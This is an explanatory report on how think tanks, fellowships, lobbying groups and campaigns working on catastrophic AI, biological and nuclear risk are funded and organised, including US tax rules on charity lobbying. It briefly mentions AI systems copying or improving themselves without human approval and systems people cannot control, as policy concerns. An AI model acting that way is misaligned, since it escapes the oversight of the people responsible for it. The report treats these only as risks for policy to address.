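# Think tanks and advocacy groups working on catastrophic technology risk: who funds them and how new ones start

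## What these organisations are and why they depend on donors

Catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology causes deaths or disruption on a global scale. The usual examples are artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. A small number of nonprofit organisations try to lower the risk by changing what governments do. They study possible rules, explain them to officials and press legislators to pass them. Very few could cover their costs from sales, so they rely on donations, many of them from a few wealthy people and foundations. Which policies governments consider therefore depends partly on who gives money, to whom and on what terms.

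"Catastrophic" covers more than "existential", a term common in the same literature. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), then a research centre at Oxford, used "existential" only for disasters that would permanently cut short humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered.

A think tank is an organisation that researches policy and publishes proposals for decision-makers. Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to get decision-makers to adopt it. Lobbying is the part of advocacy that asks legislators, or asks the public to press legislators, to act on specific legislation. US charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, but tax law defines it more narrowly than everyday speech, which uses the word for almost any meeting with an official. The tax authority, the IRS, counts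 bills, resolutions and referendums as legislation, but not the actions of executive agencies and courts. An employee is therefore lobbying if she asks a senator to vote for a bill that orders the Commerce Department to write a safety rule, but not if she asks the department itself to write the rule. BoardSource's *What is Lobbying?*, a guide for nonprofit boards, also excludes nonpartisan analysis of a bill and testimony that a committee has requested in writing.

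### One proposal in four pairs of hands

Laboratories buy custom DNA by sending a genetic sequence to a company, which builds the molecule and ships it. Some sequences belong to dangerous viruses. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome using an invented company name and the address of a London house (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). The obvious precaution is screening, in which the seller compares each order with a database of pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is before filling, delaying or refusing the order.

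Suppose a nonprofit proposes a law requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States to screen every order. Four people work on the proposal.

The researcher finds out whether the law would help. She counts the sellers, estimates the cost of a check and tests how many dangerous orders get through, and she may conclude that the proposal is bad. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), a real study of this kind, reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify.

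The adviser takes such findings to officials who have a decision to make. He explains to an agency why very short sequences set off false alarms, or answers a committee's written questions about cost. He is useful because officials trust him to describe the drawbacks too.

The lobbyist works on a particular bill, such as the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write screening rules, provide for surprise tests of sellers, and make a company that broke the rules liable for up to $750,000. When the lobbyist asks a senator to co-sponsor it, her request meets both parts of the test for direct lobbying in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), because it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it.

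The campaigner tries to influence what other people tell the senator. He places articles, finds well-known signatories and organises constituents. Writing that companies should screen DNA orders is advocacy, but if he also asks readers to phone the senator about the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, he is lobbying as well.

Real organisations mix these jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed the bill when the senators introduced it, according to Rocco's *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*. The director of the Center for Health Security, a university centre, also praised the bill and hoped for its prompt enactment in *CHS commends senators new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026), which goes some way beyond neutral advice. FAI, the think tank that published *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening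 and Recordkeeping* (2026), helped to organise an open letter that June. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 leaders in AI and national security among the signatories, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Why the work has few paying customers

Protection from a global catastrophe is what economists call a public good. No one can shut others out of it, and one person's share leaves no less for the rest. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by an Australian minister, puts the difficulty in a line of algebra. Let *M* be the effort that goes into reducing the risk. The marginal social benefit (what one more unit of effort is worth to everybody) exceeds the marginal private benefit (what it is worth to whoever pays for it):

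MSB(*M*) > MPB(*M*)

Whoever pays to reduce a risk weighs only their own benefit against the cost, and so spends too little. If a US screening law protected everyone alive equally, for example, Americans would receive about 4 per cent of the benefit, because they are about 4 per cent of the world's population, but their firms and taxpayers would bear the cost. Each government therefore has reason to wait for another to act. People not yet born would benefit too, but they cannot vote, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them.

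The case for more spending does not rest entirely on how much weight future generations deserve, which is a contested moral question. The lecture cites a model by the economist Charles Jones in which, on some assumptions, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year to reduce AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

The same lecture divides the causes of risk into the stock of dangerous capability, which raises the probability of extinction, and the stock of defences, which lowers it. A company can sell a more capable product, but much of the gain from a better defence goes to its rivals and to later generations. Politicians have a related problem because when a precaution works, there is no event they can point to.

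The firms that bear the costs of a rule, by contrast, know who they are and can hire lobbyists, as the AI industry does. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's spending for the quarter at $5.9 million. These company totals cover every issue the companies lobbied on and do not show which side they took. DNA screening shows that not all the money is against regulation, although Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group,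 as saying that it is.

Major American DNA manufacturers want a law that covers the whole market because a firm that screens carefully pays for it and then loses orders to firms that don't. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also raises the possibility that large firms stand to gain from a rule because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The AI executives who signed the open letter gave up even less, since the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA companies and hardly at all on AI developers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Screening is therefore easy for them to support, whereas a rule that limited how companies train or release AI models would put the cost on the signatories themselves.

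The public-goods argument explains why customers and governments pay too little for this work, but not why donors pay for it. A donor gets no more protection from her gift than a neighbour who gave nothing. Philanthropy makes up part of the shortfall only because some people care about the outcome for its own sake and are rich enough for their money to make a visible difference. There is no economic guarantee that there will be enough of these donors or that they will choose well.

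### What other money can and cannot buy

Government contracts pay for a great deal of policy research. The best-known organisation funded this way is the RAND Corporation, which grew out of a US Air Force project in the 1940s and employs Epstein and colleagues. Contracts work well for questions a department already wants answered but much less well for proposals it dislikes, and federal contracting rules do not let contractors charge the government for lobbying it. Government funding also depends on political attention. Mehta and Hopkins describe biosecurity work at the US health department that stalled after cuts to staff and budgets.

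Companies can fund technical standards when they want the result anyway. In 2006 seven DNA companies formed a consortium to harmonise their screening and lobby for sensible regulation. It worked out with the FBI how a seller should report a suspicious order. But the consortium ran on volunteer labour, Epstein and colleagues note, and eventually became inactive. For work on AI rules, the larger problem with company funding is credibility. Few readers would trust a study of whether AI companies need licences if those companies had paid for it. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025), who has advised one of the field's funders in three grant rounds, urges donors to support projects that have no path to revenue or that seeking revenue would compromise.

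Membership fees leave an organisation freer, but they are hard to collect for a cause that benefits everyone. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people who will benefit whether or not they contribute have little reason to contribute. Walker (1983), in *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, surveyed national membership groups and received 564 usable replies. Almost 80 per cent of the groups were based on a profession or an industry, and only about a fifth were open to any citizen. Walker concluded that a group's survival depended even more on outside money than on recruiting members. However, a summary of the paper on Wikisum, an anonymous set of graduate students' notes, says that he "demonstrates almost nothing".

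The retort is harsh, but the evidence does have limits. Walker could question only groups that had survived, and he excluded university research centres and many other nonprofits without members, including most think tanks. Later work still supports his findings. *Resources and Agendas* describes citizens' groups as unusually reliant on individual donors and foundations. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), a survey of 60 founders, lists growing activity by patrons among the main reasons such groups multiplied.

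Universities pay professors, lend their name and allow research that no client has asked for. But they reward publication more than a well-timed memo to a committee, and they seldom pay for a campaign. Often the money still comes from donors and passes through the university. For example, the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins ran a biosecurity fellowship around a 2018 conference with a $127,600 outside grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security — SynBioBeta 2018 Meeting*.

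### From a donor to a decision

The path from a donation to a government decision has five steps: a donor gives money, a grantmaker decides or recommends where it should go, an organisation spends it, the organisation produces something meant to affect policy, and a government makes a decision.

A small grant shows the early steps clearly. Good Ventures' *BioBricks Foundation — Biosecurity Activities at SB7.0* records an award of $152,950 in April 2017 to the BioBricks Foundation, which holds conferences on synthetic biology. The donor, Good Ventures, is the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker was Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. One of its staff investigated the request. According to Open Philanthropy's write-up of the same title, the money paid for a panel and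 for a fellowship that brought together 30 young scientists and policymakers from 20 countries. The fifth step cannot be observed, because even if one of those fellows some day writes a country's screening rules, nobody will be able to tell how much the grant contributed.

An older grant supported work that came closer to a government decision. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which has its own staff and so combines the first two steps, spent nearly $10 million on synthetic biology over a decade. According to the foundation's *Synthetic Biology*, an early grant led to an October 2007 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics laboratory, with academic and think-tank co-authors. One option in the report was for sellers to use approved screening software. The US government issued its first screening guidance in 2010.

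The dates weaken the case that the report led to the guidance. The government group that wrote the guidance first met in June 2007, four months before the report appeared, and it was responding to an official advisory board. The guidance was also voluntary. The federal government made screening a condition of its research money only in 2024, ten years after Sloan had ended the programme. A new administration reopened that policy in 2025, and the White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. The replacement still does not cover buyers who take no federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* criticises this gap and asks Congress to close it. A funder that had judged the 2007 report by the rules in force when its programme ended would have called it a failure.

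An organisation can spend a general support grant on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists $4 million in general support for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. A project grant pays for one named activity, such as the $250,000 for conference places in Open Philanthropy's *Science History Institute Conference Fellowships*. A seed grant is the first sizeable grant to a new organisation, and a renewal is a further grant from the same funder when an earlier one is running out.

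Runway is the number of months an organisation can operate on the money it has. A think tank with $900,000 in the bank and costs of $75,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. If its funder needs six months to decide on a renewal, the director must apply within six months, perhaps before the first report is finished. Zvi argues that this cycle distorts the work, because people who must keep justifying their existence choose projects that look good to a funder.

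### A short history

The field began in 1945, when scientists from the atomic bomb project founded the Federation of American Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy, which it enacted in 1946. Little more than a decade after the first bombs, a few leaders had enough of them to destroy civilisation. 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks* treats this as the start of a new age. An early donor, the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in 1957, at the first of a long series of conferences. In 1962 the physicist Leo Szilard founded what became the Council for a Livable World, which raised money for Senate candidates who favoured arms control.

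Work on biological risk gained a major private funder in 2000, when the Sloan Foundation opened a biosecurity programme, a year before the anthrax letters. The programme spent $44.1 million before it ended in 2010. The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative in 2001, and despite its name it worked on biological threats from the start. Open Philanthropy had entered the field by 2016. Its grants included $520,000 over three years to help iGEM, a student competition, hire safety staff (*iGEM Synthetic Biology Safety and Security 2016*).

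The nuclear scientists started by lobbying about a weapon that already existed. Work on AI risk started with research, at the Singularity Institute in 2000 and the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, when the systems that worried the researchers were still hypothetical. The Future of Life Institute followed in 2014, and centres devoted to AI policy opened at Oxford in 2018 and at Georgetown University in Washington in 2019. Organisations built mainly to persuade legislators came last, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a subject for Congress. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, opened in 2023 and had run out of money by 2025.

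## The organisations and what each kind does

"Think tank" and "advocacy group" are loose labels, and several organisations in this field fit both. Sorting them by what they produce is more useful, because that determines whom they hire, whose trust they need and what a donor can check. Some publish studies and some train officials. Others try to win votes in a legislature, shift public opinion or help governments reach an understanding.

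### Research institutes

Research institutes employ specialists to write analysis for officials and, increasingly, for AI companies. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in Oxford about ten years ago and moved to London in 2025. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 40 full-time staff and spending of $11.9 million, almost twice the previous year's. By comparison, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing runs on roughly $10 million a year, according to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). GovAI's funders include Coefficient Giving; Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors; and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

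AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a minister cannot tell from a test score how serious the risk is. In a 2025 GovAI study, Luca Righetti built a simple model to turn such scores into estimates of risk, using past attacks, expert estimates and forecasts. He considered a case in which AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. This implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate of deaths depends heavily on how severe such an epidemic would be. Eleven outside reviewers reached similar middle estimates, all with wide uncertainty.

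The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) often works to a legislature's timetable. In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that included a moratorium on state AI laws. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule lets senators strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. LawAI published an analysis of the moratorium's problems under that rule and briefed congressional staff. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, though LawAI's analysis alone does not explain so wide a margin. LawAI spent $5.1 million that year, including events and offices as well as pay. Its staff grew from 20 to 28, so it spent roughly $210,000 per person on an average staff of 24.

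The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is best known for work on computer chips and security. Two bills in Congress incorporated its research, according to IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025). The Chip Security Act drew on its work on location verification, a way to check which country an exported chip is in, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act drew on its proposal for a whistleblower programme at the agency that enforces export controls. IAPS names Open Philanthropy, SFF, allied governments and individuals as its funders, according to Longterm Wiki. A fourth institute, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also translates Chinese policy documents that few people in Washington could otherwise read. Its interim director, Helen Toner, sits on GovAI's board, and such overlaps are common because the field is small.

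### Fellowships that place experts in government

The research institutes also train people, and far more apply than they can take. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025 and hosted about 80 fellows (its report gives 74 in one place and 81 in another). IAPS chose 29 people from over 5,600 applicants. About 60 per cent of GovAI's fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. GovAI and LawAI both describe a shortage of expertise in government, but these figures suggest there is no shortage of willing applicants.

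The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, tries to bring specialists in AI and biotechnology into government. It trains them and places them in a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank for up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026). The charity evaluator Founders Pledge, in its assessment *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, sees a role for an outside body because government hiring is slow and hard to navigate, and government pays scientists much less than companies do. The institute had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and expected to place another 35 in 2026, according to *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement it published early that year.

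Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024 and took in $13.1 million, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of Horizon's tax filings. It had assets of $20.0 million, enough to cover nearly four years of spending at that rate. The largest recorded grant was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Several million dollars more came through institutions such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which hold money for other donors, so the filings do not show who gave it.

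Talos runs a comparable fellowship for European AI policy. TechCongress is older and covers more subjects. Its sixteenth cohort, in 2026, sent 15 technologists to Congress to work on subjects from data privacy to energy, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. Fellowships are hard to evaluate because their output is the people they train.

### Groups that lobby legislators

Lobbying groups use other people's research to draft bills and win co-sponsors and votes. They need staff whom legislators already know and money they can legally spend on lobbying. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) works mainly in Washington and is led by Brad Carson, a former congressman. Carson also helped start Public First, which spends money on elections. The AI Policy Network also lobbies Congress. The CAIS Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San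 Francisco.

Encode and the Secure AI Project have put much of their effort into state legislatures. In California, an outside group can officially sponsor a bill, which means it helps write the bill and organises support for it. Both groups sponsored the AI safety law that California passed in 2025. Encode began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in criminal justice and started working on catastrophic risk later.

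These groups are unevenly funded. In 2025 ARI had large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its charitable and its lobbying work, and Encode had a fairly large one from the Future of Life Institute. The AI Policy Network, the Secure AI Project and the CAIS Action Fund were still looking for funds.

### Public campaigns

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers and street protests. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments for six months. Much of FLI's independence from other funders comes from a very large cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. FLI also makes grants.

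ControlAI, a British group that began in October 2023, has published the most detail about its method. It wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It copies the way companies organise sales. A staff member briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction and asks them to sign a public statement. The group then tries to get those who sign to go further through speeches, debates and amendments. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) says that the team has fewer than 15 people and that about half the UK lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign.

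By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, count 21 public declarations on extinction risk or preventing superintelligence by UK lawmakers whom the group had briefed. There were also two debates in the House of Lords and one amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which the Commons had not yet considered when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* appeared. The numbers fall at each step from signatures to declarations, debates and amendments. The statement is also milder than the campaign. It warns that superintelligence would compromise national security but calls only for "binding regulation" of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised, so a lawmaker could sign it and still vote against a ban.

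### Diplomacy between states

A few groups work on agreement between governments, much as the Pugwash conferences did for nuclear weapons. They hold meetings, develop shared vocabulary or produce joint statements, and they depend on being acceptable to both sides. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in Geneva, advises diplomats at the United Nations. The Safe AI Forum brings senior Chinese and Western scientists together in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, publishes reports in English on AI safety in China and advises Chinese developers.

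When an official proposal would be risky, officials can learn from scientists' statements which commitments the other side's experts consider reasonable. These statements do not bind the scientists' governments.

### Organisations on biological and nuclear risk

Organisations in the older fields do the same kinds of work, but one organisation often does several kinds. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has studied biological threats since 1998 and runs exercises in which former officials play out an imaginary epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) does research and diplomacy, and sometimes helps set up practical projects. It used $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to help the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, so that countries would have less reason to enrich uranium themselves. NTI also created IBBIS, a Geneva organisation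 that opened in 2024 and gives DNA sellers free software for screening orders, which can make screening cheaper without new legislation.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) publishes facts about nuclear forces that governments prefer not to discuss. FAS's *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* compared satellite images of Lakenheath, an air base in England, with US Air Force budget documents. The documents described 22 protected aircraft shelters, but images from February 2025 showed a new security perimeter around only 10. FAS has since found evidence that this perimeter was not formally part of the budgeted project. Legislators and journalists can use such findings to question ministers.

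The table gives the basic facts for some of the main organisations.

| Organisation | Kind | Began | People and money | One output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Research | 2016 | 40 staff; $11.9 million in 2025; Coefficient Giving, SFF, Longview | Cost comparison of data centres in the US and the UAE |
| LawAI | Research | 2019 | 28 staff; $5.1 million in 2025 | Analysis of the moratorium on state AI laws |
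| IAPS | Research | 2023 | 10 new staff in 2025; Open Philanthropy, SFF, allied governments | Research on location checks for chips |
| CSET | Research | 2019 | $55 million from Open Philanthropy to start | Translations of Chinese policy documents |
| Horizon | Placement | 2022 | $5.2 million in 2024; Good Ventures | More than 80 fellows placed by early 2026 |
| ARI | Lobbying | 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Endorsement of the DNA-screening bill |
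| Encode | Lobbying | 2020 | FLI, SFF | Sponsorship of California's AI safety law |
| ControlAI | Campaign | 2023 | Fewer than 15 staff in 2025 | Statement with 125 UK signatories |
| FLI | Campaign | 2014 | Vitalik Buterin | Open letter of March 2023 |
| Simon Institute | Diplomacy | 2021 | Astralis Foundation | Advice to UN diplomats |
| NTI | Nuclear and biological | 2001 | Ted Turner at the start | Reserve of reactor fuel |

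### Inside access or public pressure

People who help officials write rules have to keep the officials' trust, and officials are unlikely to give that work to someone who is organising protests against them. GovAI's policy director was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and LawAI's director was a legal adviser on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and adding a few words to a code that companies follow may do more good than holding a large demonstration.

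Miotti and colleagues reply that governments rarely take bold positions on their own. Ministers respond to colleagues, advisers, newspapers and voters, and will ignore a demand that comes from one small faction. On this view, insiders can improve the details of a policy a government already wants, but cannot persuade it to adopt an expensive one.

ControlAI's record in Britain only partly supports this argument. Its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to lawmakers, and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* estimates that these produced five to ten of the signatures. Most of the rest seem to have come from face-to-face briefings, which insiders also give. Public pressure may matter more later, when a government has to make real sacrifices, but the British campaign has not reached that point.

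### Modest rules or a halt

On 3 September 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills on AI. One bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI and ban systems that people cannot fully control, according to Sanders's office. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The other bill, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have a federal agency publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that companies would be free to ignore the guidelines.

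LawAI makes a careful case for modest rules. It argues that governments may stifle useful technology if they regulate too early, or lose control if they wait too long. Its proposal, "radical optionality", is to give regulators information, expert staff and legal powers now, so that they can act quickly once the danger is clearer.

This is a good plan if the warning comes in time, but those who want a halt doubt that it will. Miotti and colleagues argue that experts disagree about every method of building superintelligence safely and agree only that it will not kill anyone if nobody builds it. They expect half-measures to leave the danger in place, but concede that a ban would mean giving up economic and military advantages, and that its supporters would need costly rewards and penalties to get reluctant countries to join.

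*$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance of achieving a ban on artificial superintelligence at about 10 per cent if ControlAI had $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. A footnote says the figures come "mostly" from "gut feeling", and one reader objected that nothing else supported the headline. The footnote lists six barriers, including making the issue one of the ten most prominent in the United States and in two or three other major countries, and then getting the major powers to join a ban or deterring those that refuse. If the six were independent and equally hard, ControlAI would need about a 68 per cent chance of clearing each one to reach 10 per cent overall, which looks generous for the last two or three.

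Another reader objected to the political assumption behind ControlAI's plan, which is that hardly anyone wants to die, so people who fail to act mostly haven't been told about the danger. But AI companies know the argument well and continue to build, and a government that fears a rival may do the same, so information alone will not settle the conflict.

The two camps can still support the same bill, though for different reasons. In 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and Lieu's office listed ARI, the AI Policy Network and ControlAI among its supporters. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compared the switch to the brakes that let cars go fast, meaning that people adopt a technology sooner when they can stop it. ControlAI, by contrast, wants some of the most powerful AI systems never to be built. It does not support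 moratoriums on data centres, because it thinks they do not address the risk of extinction.

### Naming extinction or starting with nearer harms

Much of the field's work in Washington hardly mentions catastrophe. GovAI's American research in 2025 covered jobs, exports and the cost of data centres, and IAPS wrote about smuggled chips. Officials already have powers and budgets to deal with these subjects. IAPS noted that the policy debate shifted that year towards innovation and infrastructure, and a group that ignored the shift would have had fewer meetings. This work can also help with catastrophic risk. A government that wanted to limit dangerous AI, for example, would need to know where the chips were. LawAI favours rules on computing power partly because inspectors can find and count chips far more easily than data or algorithms.

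ControlAI used to work on more immediate harms too, and campaigned against deepfakes in its first year. Since the end of 2024 it has campaigned only on extinction risk, and it treats staff time spent on job losses or autonomous weapons as a failure. It reasons that people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for a weak law, but those who expect superintelligence to kill them will not. Its earlier, broader work has left some mistrust, and a critic accused the group's leaders of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other issues. Miotti replied that they had discussed extinction risk openly for years, including in a 2023 article for *TIME*.

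The British signatures are evidence that a lawmaker can hear the word "extinction" and remain willing to engage. They are weaker evidence that using the word leads to better laws, because these lawmakers had chosen to take the meeting and the statement they signed was moderate. Nobody has tested this by presenting different versions of the argument to similar lawmakers and tracking what they later do.

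### Where the organisations are

Most of these groups work in Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area or the south of England, and they are becoming more concentrated there as they grow. GovAI planned a Washington office for 2026, and LawAI divides its staff mainly between Washington and Cambridge. Brussels has a smaller cluster that deals with the EU's AI Act, and Geneva has one because of the United Nations. China has Concordia AI and few other independent groups, partly because Chinese law tightly restricts foreign-funded advocacy.

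Elsewhere, an organisation's work in a whole country may depend on one person. In early 2026 ControlAI had one staff member each in Canada and Germany, and had not yet established a presence in France, Italy or Japan. Africa, Latin America and South Asia have very few organisations of any kind working on catastrophic AI risk, although the ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers. Some funders have noticed the gap. The Astralis Foundation concentrates on Asia and Europe and supports the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute and LawAI's EU team, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

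Some of the concentration makes sense because the companies that build the most advanced AI are mostly American and the rest are mostly Chinese. But competition for legislators' time is also fiercest in Washington. Miotti and colleagues report that ControlAI's only employee in Canada, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. In February 2026 he held more meetings with representatives than any corporate lobbyist or other advocate in the country. They estimate that about $5 million a year on top of the $50 million would put at least one advocate in many more countries, including almost all of the G20.

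## Legal forms and what each lets a donor pay for

An American donor who wants Congress to pass a DNA-screening law could pay for a study of the law, for lobbyists, or for advertisements that help the law's supporters win elections. To fund all three, she would probably need to give to several organisations, because an organisation's legal form determines what a gift may buy. It also determines whether she can deduct the gift from her taxable income and whether the public learns her name.

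### Charities and the limit on lobbying

Most American research institutes and fellowships in this field are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, or work through one. Individuals, companies and foundations can all give to them, and gifts are tax-deductible, but charities may not take part in election campaigns. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Present Law and Background Relating to the Federal Tax Treatment* (2022) contrasts this ban with the rules for other exempt groups. Charities report their large donors to the IRS, but the public generally cannot see the names, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Private foundations are an exception because their tax returns are public and list every grant, which is how outsiders know what Good Ventures gave Horizon.

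A charity may lobby, but by default lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what it does, and the law gives no figure for "substantial". A charity that lobbies too much in a single year can lose its tax exemption. The IRS can also charge it 5 per cent of that year's lobbying costs, and charge its managers another 5 per cent if they approved the spending knowing that the charity was likely to lose its exemption.

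Since 1976, most charities have been able to file a short form to choose a numerical limit on lobbying spending instead, under section 501(h). The limit is a share of what the charity spends on its mission, and the share falls as the budget grows. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the rates, which work out as follows for a charity that spends $2 million a year:

| Part of the budget | Rate | Permitted lobbying |
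|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Last $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| Total: $2,000,000 | | $250,000 |

No more than a quarter of the allowance, in this case $62,500 of $250,000, may go to grassroots lobbying (asking the public to press legislators). At LawAI's average cost of about $210,000 per employee, the full allowance would pay for little more than one full-time lobbyist.

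The lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million, which a charity reaches when it spends $17 million a year. A charity that spent $100 million could therefore use only 1 per cent of its budget for lobbying, compared with 12.5 per cent for the charity in the table. If the smaller charity spent $300,000 on lobbying, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $50,000 above its allowance, or $12,500. It would risk losing its tax exemption only if it lobbied too much over a four-year period.

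The Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* lists other advantages of the numerical test. Only activity that costs money counts, so volunteers can telephone senators without using up the allowance. Managers face no personal penalty. The legal definition of lobbying is also so narrow that many think tanks never come near their limit. The limit matters much more to a group whose main work is getting a bill through Congress.

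### What foundations can pay for

A private foundation is a charity that usually gets its money from one person, family or company, and it works under stricter rules than the charities it supports. It owes a 20 per cent tax on any money it spends on lobbying or earmarks for lobbying in a grant to a charity. The tax covers earmarked grants because a foundation could otherwise avoid it by paying someone else to lobby.

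Under current rules, a foundation can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, provided that no agreement, written or oral, directs the money to lobbying. The Treasury issued final regulations on lobbying by charities and foundations in the IRS's *Treasury Decision 8308* (1990). Suppose a foundation gives $500,000 in general support to the $2 million charity above. If the charity's director decides on her own to spend some of it on a lobbyist, the spending counts against the charity's allowance and the foundation owes no tax. If the grant letter had set aside $50,000 to lobby for the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, the foundation would owe $10,000.

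A foundation can also fund a project that includes some lobbying, as long as its grant is no larger than the project's non-lobbying budget. If a screening project costs $300,000, including $40,000 for lobbying, the foundation can give up to $260,000, and the charity has to find the rest elsewhere. A charity that receives only project grants from foundations may therefore be unable to lobby at all, even if it is far below its legal limit.

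A donor-advised fund is an account that a charity, such as the National Philanthropic Trust, holds for a donor. The donor takes her tax deduction when she puts the money in and recommends grants later, but the charity legally owns the money. These funds can easily support 501(c)(3) charities. They can give to other kinds of nonprofit only for charitable purposes and with extra supervision, which many of the charities that run them will not take on. They cannot pay for election campaigns.

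### Social welfare organisations

A group that wants to lobby without a limit usually registers as a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), which lets it spend its whole budget on lobbying for its cause. It may also support or oppose candidates, as long as this is not its primary activity. Lawyers commonly take this limit to mean less than half of the group's spending.

Donors to a 501(c)(4) give up the tax deduction they would get for giving to a charity. If the deduction saves a donor 35 cents on the dollar, a $1 million gift costs her $650,000 when it goes to a charity and the full $1 million when it goes to a 501(c)(4). A correction to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* notes that a donor who gives a 501(c)(4) stock that has risen in value still avoids the capital gains tax she would owe if she sold it first. That could matter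 a good deal to employees of AI companies, who hold a lot of stock.

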